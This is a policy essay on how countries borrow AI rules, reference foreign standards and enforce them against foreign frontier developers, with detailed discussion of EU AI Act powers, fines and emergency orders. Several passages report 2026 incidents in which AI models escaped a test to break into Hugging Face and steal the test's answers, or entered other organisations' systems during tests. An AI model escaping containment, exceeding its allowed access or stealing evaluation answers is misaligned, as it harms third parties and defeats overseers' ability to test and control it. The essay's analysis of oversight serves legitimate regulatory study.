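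Taiwan copied the least from abroad. Its AI act sets principles for the government, requires the digital ministry to develop a risk classification that fits international ones, and gives ministries two years to revise other laws. The digital ministry can therefore follow foreign practice as that practice changes, but the act alone would not stop companies from doing anything.

AI Policy Observatory's *All country summaries* describes two risk categories in Brazil's bill, excessive risk (which the bill bans) and high risk. A regulator could later revise the lists for both. People affected by AI would have the right to know that they are dealing with it, to get an explanation of its decisions and to contest them. The bill also has its own rule on liability for damage.

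Critics of the Brazilian bill object that the AI Act relies on related EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act and the Data Act, which Brazil lacks. They have a point, but Brazil does have a general data protection law modelled on the GDPR. Its history also shows how long a borrowed law can take to work. The law took effect in September 2020, before its enforcement authority was fully running. In July 2023 the authority imposed its first fine, 14,400 reais (about $3,000), on a small telemarketing company. A year later it temporarily barred Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. The AI bill went to the Chamber of Deputies after the Senate vote, and the Senate must vote again if the Chamber changes the text.

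A rule copied from another jurisdiction also doesn't change when the original does. Vietnam's law gives companies until 1 March 2027 to bring existing AI systems into line, and until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. The EU has postponed its duties for listed high-risk uses to December 2027 because the technical standards were late. A Vietnamese bank may therefore have to check its credit-scoring software three months before a European bank does, without the European standards for doing so.

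Bahr also lists Canada as drawing on the AI Act, but Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

### Can a rule keep its meaning abroad?

In *Legal Transplants* (1974), the Scottish legal historian Alan Watson argued that law changes mainly through borrowing. Roman contract rules, for example, outlived Roman society by many centuries and served merchants who knew little about Rome. Watson thought a legislature could successfully adopt a foreign rule without understanding the society that produced it.

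Pierre Legrand, a comparative lawyer, denied that rules can move from one country to another in *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"* (1997). For Legrand, a rule consists of words together with the meaning that local judges, officials and citizens give them. Only the words can cross a border, so the receiving country always ends up with a different rule.

Which of them is right about AI seems to depend on the type of rule. A compute threshold means much the same in South Korea as in the EU, as long as officials count FLOP in the same way. A requirement for "appropriate" human oversight fits Legrand's argument better. In the EU, companies can dispute its meaning before independent courts and will eventually have harmonised standards to consult, whereas in Vietnam or Kazakhstan the ministry will mostly decide what it means. Rules for frontier AI have the same problem, because the hardest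 question, how much risk is acceptable, is almost entirely a matter of judgement.

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard compared 49 countries on what they called legality, meaning how well legal institutions work in practice. Their index combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risk that a government would break contracts or seize property.

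"Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect" divides countries into those that developed their own legal order and those that received one from abroad. It counts a receiving country as receptive if the country adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles. It then estimates how legality depends on this history and on the legal family, and how income per person depends on legality.

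How a country received its law affected legality more than whether the law was English, French or German. Countries that imported law without adapting it or being familiar with it had markedly weaker legality and, through this, lower incomes. The effect of legal family varied with the measure of legality.

The study's ratings largely reflect the opinions of investors and business analysts, who may rate a legal system more highly because the country is rich. The researchers also judged receptiveness themselves, knowing how successful the countries later became. The data cover whole legal systems that countries received mostly in the 19th century or earlier, and one AI statute is a much smaller import. Still, the result fits Brazil's experience with its data protection law, which began to matter once there were officials to apply it. It suggests that a country should spend less effort matching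 the AI Act's wording and more deciding who will interpret and enforce its own version.

### Fixed and dynamic references

A legislature can also refer to a text instead of copying it. For AI, two obvious candidates are ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42001, published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC in December 2023, calls for measures such as risk assessments and internal audits, and outside auditors can certify that a company follows it. The Commission decided not to reuse this standard for the AI Act. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the American standards agency NIST in January 2023, is voluntary and groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Neither document limits what a model may be able to do, so a developer could follow both and still release a dangerous model.

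A fixed, or static, reference names one edition of a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023. If ISO revises the standard, the legal duty stays the same until someone amends the law. A dynamic reference adopts whatever version is current. Texas, a common law jurisdiction, has used one since January 2026. Its AI act gives a company a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI.

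Suppose a country outside the EU applies safety duties to models above "the threshold in Article 51 of the EU AI Act". If the reference is fixed to the July 2026 text, the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. If the reference is dynamic and the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in 2027, the duties stop applying that same day to a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP. Nobody in that country would have voted on the change, and its officials might not have noticed it.

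German law generally accepts references to a fixed version of an outside text if people can obtain it, because parliament knows what it is adopting. The Federal Constitutional Court has not banned all dynamic references, which also take in later versions. But it does not let parliament use them to hand over its law-making power unnoticed, and it is stricter where fundamental rights are at stake. A binding duty to follow whatever ISO publishes next would probably fail, since ISO is a private body that is not accountable to German voters.

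German legislators tend to write an open-ended term into the statute and use private standards as evidence of what it requires. The Energy Industry Act, for instance, requires energy installations to follow the generally accepted rules of technology, and presumes that an electrical installation does so if it meets the rules of VDE, the association of electrical engineers. The EU's presumption of conformity works in much the same way.

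The German court is especially strict about criminal law. In 2016 it struck down a penalty clause on beef labelling that referred to EU rules and let a ministry decide which breaches were crimes.

Swiss lawyers treat a dynamic reference as a delegation of law-making power, so it needs a basis in a statute and should concern technical matters. The Therapeutic Products Act provides such a basis by letting the government apply certain European Commission rules on medical devices in the version that currently binds EU member states, but only for technical or administrative details that need constant adjustment.

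Switzerland has a democratic check on bigger changes. Under its agreement to join the EU's passport-free Schengen area, it has up to two years to adopt each new Schengen rule, and parliament or the voters can refuse. In 2019, voters accepted stricter EU rules on firearms, though the government's warning that refusal could end the agreement limited their freedom to refuse.

Dynamic references also let foreign political decisions change domestic law. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Another country's statute that referred to the latest version would adopt such edits automatically. But a rule copied into domestic law can stay in force after the original is repealed. South Korea still has its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, although the American executive order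 that used the same figure has been revoked.

For frontier AI, a dynamic reference with safeguards seems the best compromise. Changes made abroad would apply after, say, three months unless a minister suspended them, but a change that reduced the number of models covered would apply only if a ministry approved it. In Germany and Switzerland, the statute would still have to define the subject and limits of the reference.

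### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI, through measures on issues such as transparency, oversight and accountability. States may vary these measures according to how severe and likely the harm is.

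The convention applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this difference in treatment to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. The Dutch government's treaty database entry on Overheid.nl, *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, records that the EU will apply the principles to companies through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures.

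The European Parliament consented to the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 15 May 2026, the EU became the first party to ratify it (Council of Europe, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including all G7 members (France, Germany and Italy through the EU), but no other ratifications.

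The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, it would take effect on 1 May.

Even once in force, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would do little about the risks of frontier models before release. It exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption might not cover a test in which an AI agent escaped and attacked a hospital, but it would cover most training runs. The convention also excludes defence, and states need not apply it to activities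 that protect their national security. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so the parties could add a protocol on frontier AI, which each state would then have to ratify.

### Switzerland's plan

The Swiss government decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt Swiss law to it. An analysis published by BAKOM, the federal communications office, found that existing Swiss law already applies to AI but would need adjustments for ratification. Moving closer to the EU AI Act would have required extensive legislation, so the government chose the convention, which required less. It plans to amend laws sector by sector, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

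Voluntary measures will supplement the statute. In October 2026 BAKOM presented a guide that helps companies and associations write their own codes of conduct on AI, with ready-made passages at three levels of detail. Companies can use it immediately. A treaty can settle the principles, but a codified system must still turn them into statutes, and the Swiss bill is running late. The Swiss Federal Chancellery had said the public consultation on a draft would open at the end of 2026, but the government now expects it to open in spring 2027. By then, more than two years will have passed since the decision, and parliament will not yet have debated the bill.

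The draft act will cover transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, none of which is specific to frontier AI. A motion by Linda de Ventura, a member of parliament, and 14 colleagues asked the government to use the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva to start negotiating a binding treaty on severe risks from highly capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported in November that the government had rejected the motion but shared some of the members' concerns.

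### The Hiroshima code

Most international texts on AI are not binding, which makes them easier to agree on than a treaty. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD and UNESCO recommendations are political commitments addressed to governments, although 193 countries support UNESCO's.

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023 is also voluntary, but it is meant for the organisations that develop the most advanced AI. Its 11 actions include finding and reducing risks before release and throughout a model's life, reporting publicly on what models can do, sharing information about incidents, and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD began collecting companies' reports on how they follow the code, and it published the first 20 that April.

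The Hiroshima code therefore covers the period before release that the Council of Europe convention mostly exempts. But no authority checks the companies' reports, and companies can choose not to submit one. A civil law country could give the code some legal weight without copying it into statute. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business already direct developers of advanced AI to it. A regulator could also treat a company's Hiroshima report as evidence of what the company knew about its model's risks, much as courts may use guidelines to judge whether someone took due care. The code is too general to be binding, since it doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should stop a release.

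### Relying on other countries' tests

Sharing test results would probably save frontier AI regulators more work than borrowing any legal text, because few people can test these models. By the earlier estimate, a unit of 36 people could test about 30 models a year. If ten countries each tested the same 30 models, they would need 360 evaluators. If each tested three and shared the results, they would need about 36 in all, or 72 if a second country repeated every test as a check.

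AI safety institutes from Britain, the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and other countries formed a network in November 2024 and have run joint testing exercises. In the first, several institutes tested the same openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how differences in method affect the results. They will need common methods before one country can safely rely on another's results. The German government is also building its own capacity to assess advanced models while supporting common safety standards, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026). Even if Germany relies mostly on foreign tests, it needs that capacity to judge whether they were good enough.

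Reliance on foreign assessments can end abruptly. Switzerland and the EU used to recognise each other's checks on medical devices. In May 2021 the EU stopped updating that arrangement after Switzerland broke off talks on a broader agreement. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU to keep selling there. Switzerland went on accepting EU certificates because its hospitals depended on the products. A country with no evaluators of its own would be worse off if it lost access to American or British test results, since there is no public certificate for frontier models to fall back on.

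Court challenges are another obstacle. If a German or Japanese authority blocked a model because a foreign institute had found that it helped with pathogens, the developer could challenge the order, and the authority would have to show its evidence. The foreign institute might want to keep its test questions secret, especially if the questions themselves are dangerous. A statute could let the authority rely on a foreign report only if it can obtain the underlying data, and let judges examine secret material in closed session. It would also need to let the authority run its own test when the two countries disagree, for example because the developer is based in the testing country, which has an interest in its success.

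## Enforcing the rules against foreign AI developers

A government that can't rely on another country's tests has to get its information from the developer, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A regulator in Brussels, Tokyo or Seoul can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou. It can threaten only what the company has or wants in the regulator's own territory, such as customers, staff and money. The EU has the most detailed powers of this kind over frontier developers, and it began to use them in August 2026.

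### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Only the Commission may enforce these rules, which avoids the kind of jurisdiction dispute in which Italy's Garante lost its fine against OpenAI.

The European Commission usually starts by requesting information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documents the act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers. A provider remains responsible for a false answer even if its lawyers wrote it.

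The Commission can also evaluate a model, using its own staff or outside experts. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. It may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the provider's information was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

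The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) brought into force the procedural rules that the Future of Life Institute had commented on in draft. It lets officials ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't see the testers' questions. Each decision on access concerns one model, so officials can demand a new kind of access without changing any rule.

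Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also request compliance with the act's basic duties for all providers, but that clause omits the additional safety duties for models with systemic risk. A separate clause covers safety measures and applies only once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. On paper, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a better safeguard than to request a withdrawal, although EU law would still require it to choose a proportionate measure. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

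Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that ignores any of these requirements up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some providers received none because the Commission had been in close contact with them in the preceding months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Providers of models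 with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies.

The incidents that prompted the harder questions came just before the enforcement powers began. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations during cybersecurity tests.

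The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, as complaining about the Hugging Face case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But a Commission official said, in a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. Both statements may be true, since the Commission did not have to pass on to Parliament what it had heard in confidence. In that case, part of Benifei's complaint should be directed at the Commission.

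Both companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews. The requests covered, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot leave. On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of the scientific panel on loss of control. In November it asked the two companies further questions, including where the incidents had affected the EU.

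By 6 December 2026, the European Commission's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to an evaluation or a fine. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The article cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

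Four months is short for a Commission investigation, but frontier AI can change a lot in that time. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". By that measure, the Commission has until early February 2027 to show that it will do more than ask questions.

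### Does the act cover an escape from a test?

The AI Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test, because the act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers cited in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) think this exemption covers both of the lab incidents.

The Commission could reply in at least two ways. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies' duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would then extend to how they test. The other reply depends on which model escaped. The Next Web reports that one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol, which outside developers were already comparing with rival products that month. If OpenAI had put Sol on the EU market by the time of the test,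 it would be hard to invoke the exemption for work before release for that model, though the exemption might still protect an unreleased one.

The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Legislators wrote that exception for planned trials with real users, so it is a poor fit for an agent that accidentally reaches the internet and attacks a working company, even though the attack happens in the real world.

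Both incidents also happened before the Commission's power to fine began, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it may not punish them for that conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company had kept running unsafe tests after 2 August or had answered its questions incompletely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and investigative steps interrupt that period.

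If the EU's judges accept the broad reading of the exemption, the Commission can't reverse that reading by guidance or delegated act, because a law's scope is clearly one of its essential elements. Parliament and Council would have to amend the act to cover dangerous tests. Until then, the EU could question a developer about an escape but might not be able to penalise the developer for it.

### Three maximum fines

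Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion last year breaks the rules in the EU, Japan and South Korea. The right-hand column shows how long the company would take to earn the amount of the fine.

| | Maximum fine | For this developer | Turnover lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| Japan (planned) | 100 million yen | about $628,000 | under 7 minutes |
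| South Korea | 30 million won | about $20,000 | about 13 seconds |

The Japanese amount is the least certain. It comes from Faisal's article, and the Jiji Press report *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* covers the same outline but mentions penalties without an amount. The Diet could also change the amount. It is at least plausible, because it would match the maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order under Japan's data protection law.

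South Korea's government has promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, so it will probably not fine anyone before 2027. After that, it can fine a company only for failing to tell users that a product uses AI, failing to appoint a required local representative or disobeying a ministerial order. A developer that neglects its safety duties would be fined only if it also disobeyed an order to correct the breach.

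The EU's cap depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it can lag behind the growth of AI companies. If our developer had earned $20 billion in the preceding year and $50 billion in the current one, the maximum fine would be $600 million, or 1.2% of its current turnover.

Neither the Japanese nor the South Korean figure would deter a large developer by itself. Both countries allow larger penalties in other fields. Japan's 2024 act on smartphone software provides for surcharges of 20% of the relevant sales, and South Korea's data protection law allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. But a cabinet order or presidential decree can't raise the maximum fine for AI, because only the legislature can do that. For now, the two governments depend on developers wanting to stay on good terms with them, which is a strong motive for those that sell to their ministries and banks.

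### Companies with nothing to lose locally

A fine has little effect if the regulator cannot collect it. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, disputes that EU law applies to it, and has resisted paying. American courts generally do not enforce penalties imposed by foreign governments.

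The AI Act tries to ensure that regulators have a local contact. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it puts a model on the market. The Commission can send requests to the representative, which must resign and inform the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the act. The resignation would be a useful warning, but it would leave the office without a contact when it most needed one. A representative is often a law firm or a specialised service company, with no access to the model's weights and no power to shut the model down.

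Brazil has shown how a state can enforce a duty to appoint a legal representative. In August 2024 a Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X across the country after it had closed its office there and failed to name a representative. To get its Brazilian users back, X appointed one and paid its fines, and it returned in October.

Regulators have had mixed results with the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked about DeepSeek's use of personal data in January 2025, the companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered a block, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea's authority achieved more. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, appointed a local agent, and resumed downloads in April after changing its privacy terms. A country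 of 52 million people can evidently get a foreign developer to cooperate, at least when its demands are modest.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for every power described so far. Anyone in Italy or South Korea could still download DeepSeek's weights throughout both disputes. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which developers on a blind coding leaderboard ranked above leading American models, according to The Next Web. The Commission could tell Moonshot to withdraw such a model, and Moonshot could delete the files from its own pages, but copies on thousands of private computers would keep working. Article 93 also doesn't mention the websites that host copies, so the Commission would need another law to act against them.

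A regulator can still reach companies that build on an open-weight model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that went into the original counts as a provider in its own right. If the original developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, whoever puts the model into a product for the EU market counts as its provider. Officials can then give orders to these companies, but they are often the wrong ones to order. A start-up in Lyon can decline to use a risky model, but it can't evaluate the model as its developer could, and it has no influence over a criminal who downloaded the same file.

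After an open release, a foreign regulator can do little more than discourage lawful use. Only the developer's home government could reliably stop the release beforehand, but China's draft export list would automatically license open-source releases.

### Staff, access and unverified answers

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official quoted by Soares. More than 30 companies were answering its first requests, or about one for each compliance official. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups had warned in May that the office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks.

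Staff numbers are only part of the problem, because officials also have to understand the information they receive. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports Virkkunen's statement that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. That background suits the incidents of summer 2026 fairly well, but it is less obvious that the office could judge a developer's claims about pathogens without outside experts, whom the law allows it to appoint. When appointing them, the Commission must take into account any contracts they have had with a provider in the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but it may exclude many of the few people who have tested frontier models, since developers are their main clients.

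Touzet wants the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. She seems right, since a unit of this size would need months to check thirty sets of answers properly, and a mid-sized company's copyright policy has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Until August, officials also depended on developers' goodwill to see a model. The Decoder reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with strong cyber abilities, while cooperation with Anthropic over Claude Mythos was more difficult. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP. It later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission can now demand access and fine a provider that refuses, but it has not yet publicly used that power.

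False or selective answers are harder to notice than refusals, because usually only the developer knows whether its statements about training compute, test results and security measures are true. A fine for misleading information deters developers only if someone might find out. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Of the people these channels serve, employees are probably the best source, because they can see when a company's report differs from what happened.

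In the open letter described earlier, The Future Society and others ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, withdrawal and fines. The office could start with less effort by picking one important test result from each leading developer and repeating that test itself. Its power to investigate systemic risk seems broad enough for this. Companies would have reason to report all their results accurately because they wouldn't know which one officials would choose.

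National authorities are further behind. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of a single contact point for market surveillance, which was due by 2 August 2025. The figure comes from a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the Commission's direct power over frontier models, but it matters when a local company builds a high-risk product on a foreign model, because the national authority would normally inspect the product and notice any fault first.

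### Does the size of the market make the rules effective abroad?

The law professor Anu Bradford named this idea the "Brussels effect" in 2012. On her account, EU rules spread without any treaty if the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict and customers can't move away. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run separate versions. They then apply EU rules worldwide out of self-interest.

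Foreign companies have extended some EU rules to their customers worldwide, but not others. Apple switched the iPhone to the EU's common charging port worldwide in 2023, before the rule applied. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to consumers everywhere. Facebook instead moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish company to its American one, which took them out of the GDPR's reach. Companies can vary a contract by country more easily than a charging port.

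A frontier AI developer trains a model once, at great cost, and is unlikely to train a second one for Europeans. It also has one security team and one process for managing risk, so a safety framework it adopts because of the EU will probably protect people in Brazil and Japan as well. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice. This is the best evidence so far that access to the European market can lead foreign developers to follow EU rules, although several had similar frameworks before the code existed.

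Release is much easier to vary by country. In 2024 Meta's licence for its new image-reading Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until 2025, citing EU competition rules. Neither decision was about the AI Act's safety duties, but both show that a large company may prefer to withhold a product.

Keeping an AI system off the EU market protects Europeans from a faulty hiring tool, but not from the most serious risks. Someone outside the EU could still use a model to plan an attack on a European hospital, or to make a pathogen that spreads to Europe. Exclusion from the market, the EU's strongest sanction, therefore punishes the developer without removing these dangers.

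The threat of losing market access also gives regulators only limited leverage. Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $50 billion and earns $10 billion of it in the EU. It would pay a $1.5 billion fine to keep that business. But suppose the Commission made EU access conditional on pausing the developer's most profitable model worldwide for three months. If that model brought in most of its revenue, the pause might cost about $12 billion, more than the $10 billion it would lose by leaving the EU for a year. The EU can therefore obtain fairly costly safety measures from a foreign developer, but probably not a long halt. Japan and South Korea have smaller markets, so they could demand less.

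Other countries may also imitate the EU's rules. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University expects the EU's new powers to have little immediate effect on Korean companies, but thinks the Korean government may consult the EU's detailed criteria when it amends its own rules on deepfakes and high-impact AI (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수*). A Korean authority would then enforce those rules, so enforcement would not depend on the size of the EU market.

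Trade pressure works against enforcement. In July the Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The announcement came in a week when EU fines on large technology companies ran to billions of euros, according to Fortune (2026), so Trump's threats had not stopped the Commission from fining these companies. The threats may still influence which cases it opens and when. Almost every provider it might fine under the AI Act's safety rules is American or Chinese, and officials will find it hard to convince either government that this is because American and Chinese companies build most of the models.

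Publishing the criteria for choosing cases would help show that regulators aren't singling out foreign developers, as would an early case against a European developer if the facts justified one. An independent agency might resist trade pressure better than the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, but the Meroni doctrine would limit the agency's discretion.

### Emergency orders

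Requests, evaluations and hearings take weeks or months. If an AI agent is attacking other companies' computers, a regulator may need an order that takes effect within hours. Some members of Japan's working group proposed such orders, but the group's outline leaves them out.

In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 already lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the act.

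That second condition is a weakness because a model can be dangerous even if its developer followed every rule, for instance when nobody foresaw the danger. South Korea's ministerial orders have the same gap. It would matter most in an emergency that the existing rules failed to cover. The research exemption adds to the problem, since a developer could say that an escape from a test broke no rule.

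The legal basis for interim measures may also be uncertain. The AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, and it authorises implementing acts on procedure, but it does not mention interim measures. The EU's laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, grant that power in the statute itself. A developer that received an urgent ban could argue that the Commission had used a procedural rule to give itself a new power, much as the Japanese ministry did with online medicines. The Commission could answer that it was only using an existing power more quickly. That answer seems reasonable, but a court might be asked to choose between these arguments in the middle of a crisis. Adding an article on interim measures when the act is next amended would settle the matter.

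An article that lets an official shut down a service within hours would need safeguards, because the official could use it by mistake or for political reasons. The French ruling on the TikTok block in New Caledonia suggests two, a time limit and a duty to try milder measures first. An emergency order for AI could last two weeks, and the same authority could extend it once. Any longer period would need a judge's approval. Officials should have to explain why a narrower step, such as disconnecting one agent or disabling one function, would not be enough.

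The company also needs a hearing. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, model providers have the procedural rights of the EU's general law on product inspections. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment, but in urgent cases an authority can act first and hear the company promptly afterwards. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the act. Review after a year would be of little use to a company whose main product was offline, so the court would have to decide within days whether to suspend the Commission's decision. EU courts award damages only for sufficiently serious breaches of law, so a company that lost customers because of an honest mistake by the Commission would probably get nothing.

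The evidence will often be secret, incomplete or both. The scientific panel could help by giving a short opinion within a day or two, which the Commission would publish once the danger had passed. Having a few members on call to write the opinion would be more realistic than requiring a majority vote, as the panel's ordinary alerts do.

A foreign developer might not obey an order. In 2023, OpenAI quickly complied with an Italian order by withdrawing ChatGPT from Italy, but that order applied to only one country. An order to stop an agent running on servers in Texas would go further, and the Commission could enforce it only by threatening the company's European business. The company must also be technically able to stop the agent. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow or shut down models that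 cost $100 million or more to train. If the American government could order such a shutdown, the Commission might get the agent stopped sooner by asking Washington to act than by issuing its own order.
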